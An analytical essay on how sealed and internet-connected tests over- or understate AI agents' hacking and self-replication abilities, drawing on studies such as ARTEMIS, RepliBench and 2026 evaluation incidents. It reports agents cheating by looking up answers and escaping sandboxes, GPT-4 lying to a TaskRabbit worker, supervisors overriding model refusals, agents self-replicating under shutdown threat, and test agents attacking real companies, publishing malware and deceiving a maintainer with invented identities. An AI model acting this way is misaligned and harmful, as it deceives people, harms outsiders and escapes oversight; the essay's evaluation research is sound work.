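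One of those oddities favoured the agents. Six of the ten professionals found a flaw in a server with a modern web interface, but none found the same flaw in an older server, because their browsers refused to load its outdated page. ARTEMIS worked from the command line and got in. On another system the professionals had the advantage, and eight of them found a serious flaw through a graphical interface that ARTEMIS could not operate properly. The designers of a range would probably not have thought to include the first case, though it would be easy to add now.

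### Tools, suppliers and people outside the network

Evaluators who want an internet connection most often cite the need for public tools. The university study gives this argument only modest support. The professionals relied on standard scanners and password tools, many of which an evaluator could install before the test. When ARTEMIS struggled with a product's graphical interface, it searched online for known flaws in that version, but it found minor configuration errors and missed the serious flaw. One episode proves little, but these results do not show that missing tools regularly cause tests to greatly understate what agents can do.

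Outside suppliers are harder to replace. A company runs software that other people write and update, and an attacker who compromises a supplier can reach the company through it. On a range without suppliers, even a highly skilled agent can't carry out such an attack. This matters in practice because an agent in AISI's July incident attempted one against real outsiders. Evaluators can partly fill the gap with simulations, which AISI has since used to test GPT-6 Astra for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks.

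Most cyber tests also lack human targets. Lin and colleagues list phishing and the reuse of stolen passwords among the main causes of real breaches. AISI's ranges, as Ghanem described them in 2025, started after the attacker had gained a foothold and did not test whether an agent could exploit the people inside the network. The institute's cyber team had also cut back its studies of targeted phishing because it considered that risk already well evidenced and wanted to spend its time elsewhere.

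A large network can both raise and lower an agent's score. Between them, the ten professionals found 49 distinct flaws at the university, and each found at least one critical flaw that gave control of a system. Most flaws appeared in only one or two people's reports. A range with a single planned route offers far fewer opportunities, so an agent that misses that route fails, even though it might have found another way into a real network. But a network of 8,000 machines also has thousands of places where an agent can waste time.

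### What a simulated target makes easier

In a capture-the-flag task, the agent is told that there is something to find. Lin and colleagues tested how much such information helps by giving ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four flaws that it had missed but people had found. It found each flaw at least once. When the hint was only the machine's name or a little general information, it often reported a lesser flaw and moved on. The team concluded that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising a promising weakness than exploiting one. A test that points to the weakness therefore skips the step that gave this agent more trouble.

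Evaluators sometimes narrow the task further on purpose. Irregular removes alternative solutions, such as logging in with stolen credentials, from its tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. This makes the score a cleaner measure of one skill, but it also penalises an agent that is good at finding the easy way in. The design decision therefore produces errors in both directions.

A network without internal barriers also helps the agent, because a quick scan shows it every target. This is mainly a problem with older tasks, and the newer "The Last Ones" has four subnets.

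The lack of defenders matters more, although real defenders are not always effective. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sends teams of human hackers to test important organisations. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes two such tests. One organisation's security staff stopped the intrusion within minutes, while the other's received alerts but largely let the attack continue. A range without defenders imitates the second organisation fairly well, but not the first.

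After CISA's team lost to the stronger defender, the test continued as if the team had gained access. AISI's ranges also begin at that point. This saves time and lets the evaluator study the later stages, but the score then describes only attacks in which the attacker already has access. Suppose an agent gains a foothold in one of every five companies it tries, then takes over 60% of the networks it has entered. If the two stages are independent, it takes over 12% of the companies it tries. The range score of 60% is therefore five times too high as an estimate of one company's risk. But a criminal who can have the agent try 100 companies can still expect to take over 12 of them, so a test that overstates the danger to one company doesn't necessarily overstate the danger to a whole country.

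Several groups are adding the missing defenses. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for evaluations with active defenders, and Irregular has tasks in which the agent must avoid detection by monitoring software. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds a second AI agent to defend the network. The attacking agent gets the address of an entry point but no map of the network and no passwords, so it must also explore the network itself. These features make tests more realistic and harder without involving outsiders.

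### Evidence from real software

Evaluators can also test agents on real systems with no planted flaws, without exposing strangers. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute tested several models on a staging copy of its own research platform, a duplicate that engineers use to try out changes. The copy had the same defences as the original but no real data or users. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, one model found a five-step route to other users' data that AISI's engineers had not known about, for less than £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alert system missed the agents' activity, while a more advanced one caught some of it.

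This is evidence that agents can succeed even where nobody has left them a solution. But it involved only one platform, which AISI's staff knew well, so it does not show how often agents would succeed elsewhere.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares artificial tests with field evidence on a larger scale. The research group distinguishes finding a flaw in software from developing an exploit, which is a way to use the flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into a single index. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected organisations was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

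Some observers had thought the two models were roughly equal. This confusion arose partly because some tests had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks. An easy test can therefore give every model a high score while understating the best model's lead.

Exploit development suits a sealed test well because an evaluator can put the actual program inside, but the scores still need interpretation. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, gives agents 898 real flaws and switches off some standard protections, which makes the work easier. But ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the kind of exploit the test demands, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. By that measure, a model that succeeds on half of the tasks has achieved 77% of what is possible. Its raw score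 understates its skill, and internet access would not fix that.

Epoch AI had to rely on field evidence to judge how well Mythos Preview finds flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline, soon after the model became available to Anthropic's partners. However, Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In curl, which had already been heavily audited and checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that were not real. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a clear advance in exploit development, but that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain. Using real targets made this evidence more relevant, but nobody controlled the budgets, so it couldn't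 show whether the results came from a better model or a more expensive search.

The British government used AI to examine its own public code for vulnerabilities. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, reports 407 findings across nine organisations in a month, at a cost of £13,000 in tokens. Some were critical and previously unknown, while others mattered less because another safeguard was already in place. People had to check the results, and the centre warned that a high benchmark score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. The models did this work by reading published code, so they could have done it just as well with a copy on a closed machine.

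### How looked-up answers inflate a score

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. CAISI searched the records of its past evaluations for cheating and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench task by finding a published solution online, and one in which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had done so.

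Suppose an agent can solve 40 of 100 tasks by hacking and finds published answers to 18 of the others, so it scores 58. If the evaluator reads the records and removes the 18 looked-up answers, the score drops to 40, which is correct in this case. But an agent may also look up answers it could have worked out, so an evaluator who sees 58 successes, 18 of them copied, knows only that the agent's unaided score is between 40 and 58.

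Looking things up is also part of real hacking, so CAISI rules out only information that would not be available in the real situation the test imitates. An agent may therefore read a public report on a flaw in a common product, but not a competitor's solution to the exact puzzle, with the flag included. Blocking the web would remove both, so an evaluator who wants to allow only the public reports has to open the web and use targets with no published solution. Irregular builds most of its tasks in-house, mainly so that models can't have memorised the answers in training, and this also leaves less for an agent to find online.

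Published estimates of cheating vary widely. Hamin and Edelman found that agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of all Cybench attempts, while Kouremetis found cheating of several kinds in 37.1% of successful attempts on another set of hacking tasks. Part of the gap arises because only the first percentage counts failed attempts in its total. The choice of models and tasks probably matters as well.

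AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, and that searching the internet for solutions was a common method. The institute reads the records by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models tended to bypass the restrictions of their sandbox. An open connection could therefore distort comparisons between developers by raising one company's scores more than another's.

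Agents can also cheat without internet access. CAISI found that it had left a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could read. On its private version of CVE-Bench, a set of tasks about known software flaws, agents sometimes crashed the target by flooding it with data instead of exploiting the intended flaw. This happened in at least 4.8% of the records, a much higher rate than for the looked-up flags.

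### Which kinds of test err in which direction

The evidence supports different corrections for different tasks.

| What the evaluator uses the test to judge | Likely error | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a company, judged from short puzzles | Too high | A solution exists, and the agent needs few steps to reach it |
| Attacks on a well-defended company, judged from an undefended range | Too high | Nobody responds, and the evaluator supplies the first foothold |
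| Exploit development, judged from copies of real software | Small, in either direction | The software is real, but protections and impossible tasks shift the score |
| Attacks through staff or suppliers, judged from a range with neither | Too low | The agent has no opportunity to try |
| Work across thousands of machines, judged from small networks | Uncertain | A large network has more ways in and more distractions |

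Premise 2 therefore fails as a general claim about hacking tests. It holds best for attacks through staff and suppliers, but a consenting live target may not help much with those, since the university's rules prohibited both kinds of attack. An evaluator who used real access to test them would have to involve people outside the consenting organisation, or recruit volunteers and build imitation suppliers.

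A direct test of premise 2 would run the same tasks on the same model, once sealed and once connected. None of the hacking studies described above reports such a comparison. ARTEMIS was tested on different tasks on Cybench and at the university, and the field evidence in Epoch AI's review has no sealed counterpart. Some of the needed results may already exist. For two sets of hacking tasks, Epoch AI took only the "browsing" configurations from OpenAI's published reports, which suggests that OpenAI also ran them without browsing. Outside hacking, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, cites work by the testing company Scale AI. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers and examined what happened when it blocked a website they used.

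A simple before-and-after comparison would still mix useful research with copied answers. To separate them, an evaluator would need two groups of equally difficult tasks, one with published solutions and one without. The results might look like this:

| | Sealed | Connected |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with published solutions | 40% | 65% |
| Tasks without published solutions | 40% | 50% |

In this invented example, the connection adds 10 points on tasks with no published answers, because it provides tools and documentation that the sealed test withheld. It adds 25 points on the tasks in the first row, but the extra 15 come from published answers. An evaluator who ran only those tasks would conclude that sealing the network had hidden 25 points of ability, when the true figure is 10.

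## Tests of autonomous replication: what was real, what was simulated, what people acted out

Evaluators can build a realistic hacking target by installing the same software that a real company runs. But an agent that tries to replicate on its own has to deal with organisations that choose their customers, such as banks, and evaluators have no copy of the systems and staff that make those decisions.

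Kinniment and colleagues defined autonomous replication as the ability to make money (for example, through freelance work or cybercrime), use it to get more computing power, install the model and its supporting software on new machines, and notice when a strategy has failed and try another. They did not require the agent to escape from its developer, because someone might already have leaked or stolen the model. Installing a copy takes only a suitable computer, but getting the money and the computer involves payment companies, cloud providers, and customers or victims.

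Evaluators can easily imitate a cloud provider's sign-up page, but they have to guess at the fraud checks behind it. The provider may, for example, compare the applicant's card, address and device with those used in earlier frauds. It keeps such checks secret and changes them when fraudsters adapt. People are even harder to imitate, because someone who receives an odd request may ignore it, ask a question or report it.

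### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, tested an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. The researchers told the model that it was running on a cloud server and that its goal was to gain power and become hard to shut down. They had it write plans, then worked through the steps with it, running its commands on a real server and giving it the results.

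Some steps would have been illegal or could have hurt someone if done for real. For phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or other information), the "victims" were people who had agreed to take part or ARC employees playing a role. In some cases the researchers faked a result. For instance, they told the model that it had obtained someone's identity through phishing, to see whether it would take sensible next steps. That test didn't measure whether the model could steal an identity.

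ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* describes the best-known run, in which the agent dealt with a stranger. The agent needed an account with 2Captcha, a paid service that solves CAPTCHAs, but had to solve a CAPTCHA to open one. The prompt instructed it to hire a person to do this and supplied a false name, an email address, a debit card with $250 on it, and an account on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. The team had not yet built a browser tool, so a researcher clicked and typed on the real site as the agent directed.

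The agent wrote a job description, offered $20 and hired a worker, who opened the account. Logging in required another CAPTCHA. The agent decided to give this task to another copy of itself, which would have been just as unable to solve it. A researcher replaced that idea with new reasoning that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The agent sent the worker a screenshot and got the answer, but then a second CAPTCHA appeared. The worker asked, half joking, whether the agent was a robot. The agent replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the second CAPTCHA, but it had already expired, plausibly because working through a researcher was so slow. The researcher ended the run rather than press the worker further.

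The lie drew a lot of attention, but the run is weak evidence that GPT-4 could have obtained the account by itself. The prompt contained the plan, and a researcher rescued the agent at a critical point. However, the researcher's slowness probably caused the final failure. A single run can't show whether supervision helped the agent more than it hurt.

Contact with a real worker did produce a suspicious question from someone without a script, which would have been hard to get from a simulated exchange. A colleague playing the worker might have thought to ask it, but could not have shown whether a real worker would accept the answer.

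### Twelve tasks under supervision

In the later study by Kinniment and colleagues, the team stopped giving hints, and supervisors had instructions to end a run before the agent dealt with anyone who had not consented. Four agents attempted 12 tasks each, for 48 runs in all. The agents used real rented servers and the live web, and a person approved every browser action.

The researchers supplied login details for most tasks, because their agents often failed to create accounts with services such as email providers. This let them test later steps that the agents would not have reached otherwise. But while an agent that sets up a language model on somebody else's Amazon account has shown that it can run a server, it hasn't shown that it can get an account of its own.

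One of the hardest tasks was to phish a particular Harvard student, who had volunteered. The researchers planned to intercept the agent's emails and write the student's replies themselves, following written instructions. An agent built on GPT-4 took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name, drafted an email based on what it found and made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page. It then tried to register with two real web-hosting companies. It gave up on the first after encountering a security check and got stuck clicking the wrong thing on the second.

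The agent never sent the email, so the researchers never had to play the student. If they had, they would have been judging how suspicious a student would be while knowing that the message was fake. The run is therefore good evidence that this agent couldn't get past a hosting company's sign-up process, but it doesn't show whether its phishing would have worked. Failure at an early step also left later abilities untested in AISI's work on "Cooling Tower" and in *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of hacking agents. In that study, Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed to obtain what it was supposed to reuse in a later step, which made it seem bad at reusing it.

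The models often refused to take part in the phishing. When a model refused, a supervisor replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the agent continue. This happened ten times in the run described above, about 6% of the agent's actions. Overriding refusals makes sense in a test of capability, but it removes any evidence about how likely the agent is to carry out the task without intervention.

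In one task, a simulation hid a mistake that would have stopped the agent. The agent had to make sure that its supporting software would restart if the server did. That software ran on another machine, so the researchers put a stand-in on the server. While checking its work, an agent built on Claude issued a command that would have shut down its software if it had been running there. Because the server held only a stand-in, the agent carried on.

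Most of these compromises made the tasks easier, which strengthens the study's main finding. The agents solved only the easiest tasks even though the evaluators supplied accounts, removed refusals and excused one shutdown that an agent caused itself, so they would probably have done worse without that help. The compromises become a serious weakness once agents start to pass, because evaluators then need to know how much the help contributed.

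### RepliBench

In 2025 AISI took a different approach with *RepliBench*. It worked backwards from successful replication to the abilities required, then split each ability into parts small enough to test. The four resulting domains are obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money and computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running out of human control. The domains contain 20 families of tasks. AISI's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in the text but 86 in a diagram.

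All the tests took place in a sandbox, and AISI simulated outside services wherever it could. In one family of tests, the agent had to sign up for Amazon's cloud service, with simulated confirmation codes by email and text message. In another, it had to pass a simple "know your customer" check, which financial companies use to verify a new customer's identity, by producing a selfie and a matching photograph of a forged identity card. The agents also tried to persuade simulated people to give them money, with some success.

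AISI tested seven models and charted the results of the strongest five. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest version of each task. An agent passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so one with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass about half the time. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable for a task like configuring a server, where a mistake only wastes time, but less so for an identity check. A real bank might block the applicant after the first forged card, while the mock bank resets after each attempt.

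Every model failed the identity check. AISI expected scores to improve soon, because better image generators had come out since the test. The models also struggled to set up robust copies of an agent from scratch and to extract model weights when security was more realistic.

AISI intended the benchmark mainly as evidence that a model can't replicate. A model that fails any of the component tasks probably can't, at least "under the model we are considering". AISI did not claim that a model that can do all of them could replicate. This reasoning is sound if each task is necessary, which is least clear for the identity check. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out that an agent has no legal identity as a person, so it would struggle to use ordinary banks and would depend on companies that accept cryptocurrency. An agent could also avoid paying for computers by taking over other people's.

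Models have improved quickly on the benchmark. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 families, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping them running.

The simulations may partly explain that ranking. Money and rented computers come from outside companies, which AISI had to simulate, whereas an evaluator can supply real machines for installing a copy. The models therefore did best in the area where success in a test is the weakest evidence of success outside it. AISI warns that its tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and that real replication would require an agent to do several of them in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier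 AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to.

### Adding up the parts

Suppose replication takes ten steps, and an agent completes each one 90% of the time when evaluators test the steps separately. If the steps are independent and the agent gets one try at each, its chance of completing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Small changes to these assumptions change the result a lot.

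| Assumption | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 90% at each step, one try | 35% |
| The agent notices half of its failures and gets a second try at those steps | 57% |
| The agent gets a second try after every failure | 90% |
| One try at each step, but one step really has a 10% chance | 4% |
| The same, with second tries at the other nine steps | 9% |
| One try at each step, but the agent can attempt the 10% step with 20 different companies | 34% |

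If an agent passes a mocked identity check 90% of the time but would pass the real one only 10% of the time, its chance of completing all ten steps falls from 35% to 4%. Even perfect performance on the other nine steps would raise that only to 10%. Applying to 20 companies would bring it back to nearly 35%, provided that the companies decide independently. If they share a list of suspected fraudsters, 20 applications may help little more than one. Evaluators can't find out whether companies share such a list by studying the agent.

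Steps also affect one another. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose multiplying an agent's success rates on separate stages and comparing the product with how often it completes the whole task. They express the gap as a logarithm:

gap = ln(expected success ÷ observed success)

If an agent's results on the parts of a task predict a 35% success rate but it succeeds only 20% of the time, the gap is 0.56, and something about the long run is making it do worse. An agent with the same prediction that recovers well enough to reach 57% has a gap of −0.49. The number doesn't identify the cause of a shortfall, which could be a cluttered working environment, a forgotten goal or an early mistake.

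Their examples come from software engineering. On one benchmark, agents scored about 80% or more when they started each milestone from a clean copy of the code, but at best 38% when they had to build on their own earlier work. On another, average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 36.5% when agents worked from code they had already changed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, finds the same pattern more widely and suggests that agents are bad at detecting and undoing early errors.

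An evaluator can measure this effect without real-world access by joining the mocked services into one long simulated task and comparing the result with the scores on the parts. This comparison can't show how each mock differs from the real service, because the long task and the parts use the same mocks.

### Replication from start to finish

By 2026, researchers had begun to test the copying part of replication as one continuous task. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software it needs to act as an agent. Earlier work with an open-weight model had succeeded 70% of the time, but had given the agent access to the target machine from the start.

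| Model | Runs that produced a working copy, excluding refusals |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% |

The Qwen model copied itself. The Claude and GPT agents copied a different Qwen model, because outside researchers don't have Claude's or GPT's weights.

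Opus 4.5's results show how badly an average of component scores can mislead. In all 37 runs without a refusal, it took control of the target and found the model's files. It copied the files in 32 runs and started the necessary software in 26, but only 6 runs ended with a copy that answered requests. Across the study's eight milestones, its success rate at each one it reached averages 86%. Raising that average to the eighth power would predict a total success rate of 31%, about twice the actual 16%, because its success rate was much lower at the last step than at the others. Opus 4.6, released three months later, got through that last step in 29 of 34 runs, and its total rose to 81%, an increase of which the 16% alone would have given evaluators little warning.

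Air and colleagues then moved from the laboratory network to four machines rented from cloud companies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. From a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from the first machine to the second, and its copies continued the chain to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. It was a single demonstration, but it suggests that using real, widely separated machines does not prevent self-replication.

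The researchers rented the machines, planted one easily exploited weakness on each target, left out the usual defences and told the agent where to attack, so the agents still didn't have to find a victim or a supplier. The researchers think the main obstacle outside a test would be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run a model, but they did not test whether an agent could do that.

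Even so, the study changes how to read the RepliBench results. Installing copies was among the models' weakest areas in 2025, but it now looks like much less of a barrier, at least on easy targets. An agent that steals computers also doesn't need to pass an identity check, so failing one is weaker evidence than it seemed that an agent can't replicate.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, are more cautious. They rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", the lowest grade on their scale, because one of the two studies they assessed found evidence for the capability and the other, RepliBench, found evidence against it. But they stopped looking for studies in August 2025, before Air and colleagues published theirs. The two results are also compatible, since a model may be able to copy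 itself onto a machine it already controls and still fail to get its weights past realistic security or to keep its copies running. They note that neither study showed sustained replication past a realistic series of obstacles, and the newer work hasn't shown it either.

An agent inside an AI company might not need to obtain money or machines. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust, and it expected robustness to increase substantially within months. It based this on its own tests and on confidential information from the companies, without releasing an agent to see what it would do.

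Other studies test agents' propensity to replicate. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) gave agents a computing service to run, then put it under heavy demand or threatened to shut it down, to see whether the agents would copy themselves more than they should. Air and colleagues report that over half of the models in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* tried to replicate under such pressure, while AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. The agents in these scenarios already controlled the computers they needed, so the researchers had no reason to involve outside companies.

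### Which parts a mock can test

A sealed test works well for checking whether an agent can set up a server and run a copy of a model, because the evaluator can provide real machines, real software and a real model to copy, and can easily check the result. An agent that can do this on the evaluator's machines can very probably do it on similar machines elsewhere.

Some payments can also be tested with a mock. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that buys servers and copies itself onto them. Its developers ran the unmodified software against replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a marketplace for rented servers before any full-scale live use. Bitcoin's rules are public and apply to everyone equally, so a replica can follow them closely. A replica of the marketplace can reproduce how customers order and pay, but its builders have to guess what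 the company running the real one would do if it noticed that its customers were programs.

A score against a mocked identity check applies only to one version of the check and one generation of image tools, and AISI expected its own result to go out of date quickly. A live test would have the same weakness, because it would measure one company's defences in one month. It would also mean submitting forged documents to a real financial company, which no responsible evaluator could do without that company's agreement. Uuk and colleagues suspect that, for the most dangerous abilities, highly realistic evidence may be "structurally unachievable" under responsible research practices.

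Real access would also provide only a limited test of fraud detection. If an evaluator gives an agent a valid card and a clean email address, the payment will probably go through because it is legitimate. A replicating agent might open hundreds of accounts with stolen cards, a pattern that fraud systems look for. A test with one legitimate account would therefore make replication look easier than it is, even though the bank and the payment were real.

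Scale also matters because a population of copies grows only if each copy produces more than one new copy on average. If each attempt has a 35% chance of success, three attempts per copy produce 1.05 new copies on average, and the population slowly grows. If the chance is 4%, each copy needs about 26 attempts. Whether copies survive that long depends on how quickly companies notice them and shut them down. An evaluator who supervises one agent and stops it at the first sign of trouble can't measure that, with or without real access. Banks and cloud providers are better placed to estimate it because they know how often false customers get through and how long they last.

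Tests with volunteers can only partly show how suspicious people would be of an agent. Volunteers know they are in a study, so they may be more alert than a worker handling an ordinary job, or more willing to play along. The TaskRabbit run avoided that problem by using someone who didn't know it was a test, but it recorded only one person's reaction. To estimate how often people realize they are dealing with an agent, researchers would need many such encounters, each involving another person who had not agreed to take part.

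## What happened in 2026 when agents under test reached the internet

In 2026, agents under test interacted with people and companies that had never agreed to take part, although no evaluator had planned it. The evaluators differed in how much access they meant to give. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. Irregular, which builds tests for several AI companies, mistakenly thought its tests were offline. OpenAI put a barrier between its models and the internet, but the models got past it.

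### Access granted on purpose: AISI, 25 to 28 July

AISI's 122 runs in July had an open internet connection and no cyber classifiers. Agents acted outside the scope of the test in 10 of them. AISI counted 19 such actions, all by two of the seven models tested.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
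| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, Mythos 5 went out of scope in about one run in five. The other five models stayed in scope in every run, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that goes out of scope in one run in five would still have about a 13% chance of staying in scope for all nine.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, Mythos 5. It found a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and mistakenly concluded that the project was connected with the exercise. The agent tried to get malicious code accepted into the project and invented people to vouch for it, but the project's maintainer refused. When someone else warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a false identity to support its denial. According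 to Scientific American, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

In AISI's explanation, the agents were trying to win a hard exercise, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led them to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But some agents with the right instructions behaved the same way. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed those instructions. According to the legal news service Out-Law, AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards.

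The software developer Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the missing classifiers. Those two choices explain how the agents could attack outsiders, but not why they did so in only some runs. Mythos 5 had the same connection in the 34 runs where it kept to the exercise.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and the institute stopped every run within about an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring. AISI had no system for monitoring the agents' actions in real time.

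AISI found no resulting harm, though some actions had limited effects on outsiders. For example, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped an attack. The test also took up outsiders' time, since GitHub had to help remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

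The open internet connection also made the results harder to interpret. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had set up. OpenAI reports that one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions involved an access credential that another lab's agent had left exposed. AISI had separated the agents from its other systems, but they could still find what earlier agents had left on the public internet. The 122 runs were therefore not fully independent, because an agent's result could depend on which agents had run before it.

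Even so, the live test showed AISI an omission that the test's designers had not thought of, and a sealed run of the same ranges could not have shown it. Without a connection, the agent would have had no maintainer to deceive, and the record would have contained at most a failed attempt to reach GitHub.

AISI was later able to study this behaviour without more live runs by simulating the same situation without internet access. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through simulated hacking exercises, and six sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. How well such results predict behaviour against real targets depends partly on whether the agents believed the simulation was real.

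The July runs provide much less evidence about capability. The agent failed to persuade the maintainer, but as with the TaskRabbit worker, that was only one person's reaction.

### Access left open by mistake: the tests built by Irregular

Irregular meant its capture-the-flag tests to run without internet access, and the agents were told in their prompts that they had none. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular that neither company noticed until late July. By then, Claude models had broken into the systems of several outside organisations.

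On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It reported three incidents in six runs. In September, Anthropic corrected this to four incidents in seven runs. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and one of them contained an attack from January.

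The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Recovering the known incidents is reassuring, but four is a small number for judging a search of that size.

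| Model | Runs | What went wrong with the task | What the agent did to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The agent accidentally made its own target unreachable | Took over a third party's machine and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The agent could not find the flag on the intended target | Broke into a real company and took user data |
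| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It is unclear whether the exercise had a solution within the test | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered one company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company, then stopped after recognising it as real |

In at least three of the four incidents, the agent turned to outsiders after it lost its target or failed to beat it. The January agent tried to give up eight times, but the command for abandoning the task did not work. Fixing that command, or keeping the research model's target running longer, might have prevented an attack without changing the network settings.

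The Opus 4.7 runs show that an agent told to attack a realistic fictional company can end up attacking a real one. Irregular had invented a company whose name happened to match a working website. After failing against the simulated target, the agent looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with almost the same name. The prompt had told the agent that it was offline and had set no limits on where it could search. The agent eventually recognised in all four runs that the business was real, but it never stopped the attack for that reason.

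The damage came from combining a fictional company name that matched a real one with a live internet connection. Anthropic points out that test designers often add realistic details on purpose, so an agent can't tell from a convincing target that it has left the test. A realistic detail also led Mythos 5 to act outside the test. A document in its fictional company's files mentioned a real public software registry, and the agent published its malicious software there. The registry removed it within about an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the software belonged to security companies checking new uploads.

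These accidents also provide some evidence for premise 2, that sealed tests understate ability. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent spent about 1,800 actions on the simulated target without success, and a sealed test would have recorded only that failure. Within about 50 actions of finding the real company, the agent had downloaded the email addresses of all the company's users.

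But Anthropic says that Claude used basic methods in these attacks and exploited no complex flaws. The real company was therefore an easier target than the simulated one, and the agent did not reveal a skill that the sealed test had hidden. The internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets and eventually got into one company. A range with one fixed target can't reproduce this search for a weak victim, but an evaluator could build a sealed network of many simulated companies, some of them badly protected.

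OpenAI reported a similar incident in Irregular's tests. The name of a fictional target again matched a real domain, and a model broke into the website and used credentials it found to operate the site. When OpenAI described the incident on 4 August, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's data. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names the site, so they may have been describing the same one. Opus 4.7 found user accounts on its target that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there.

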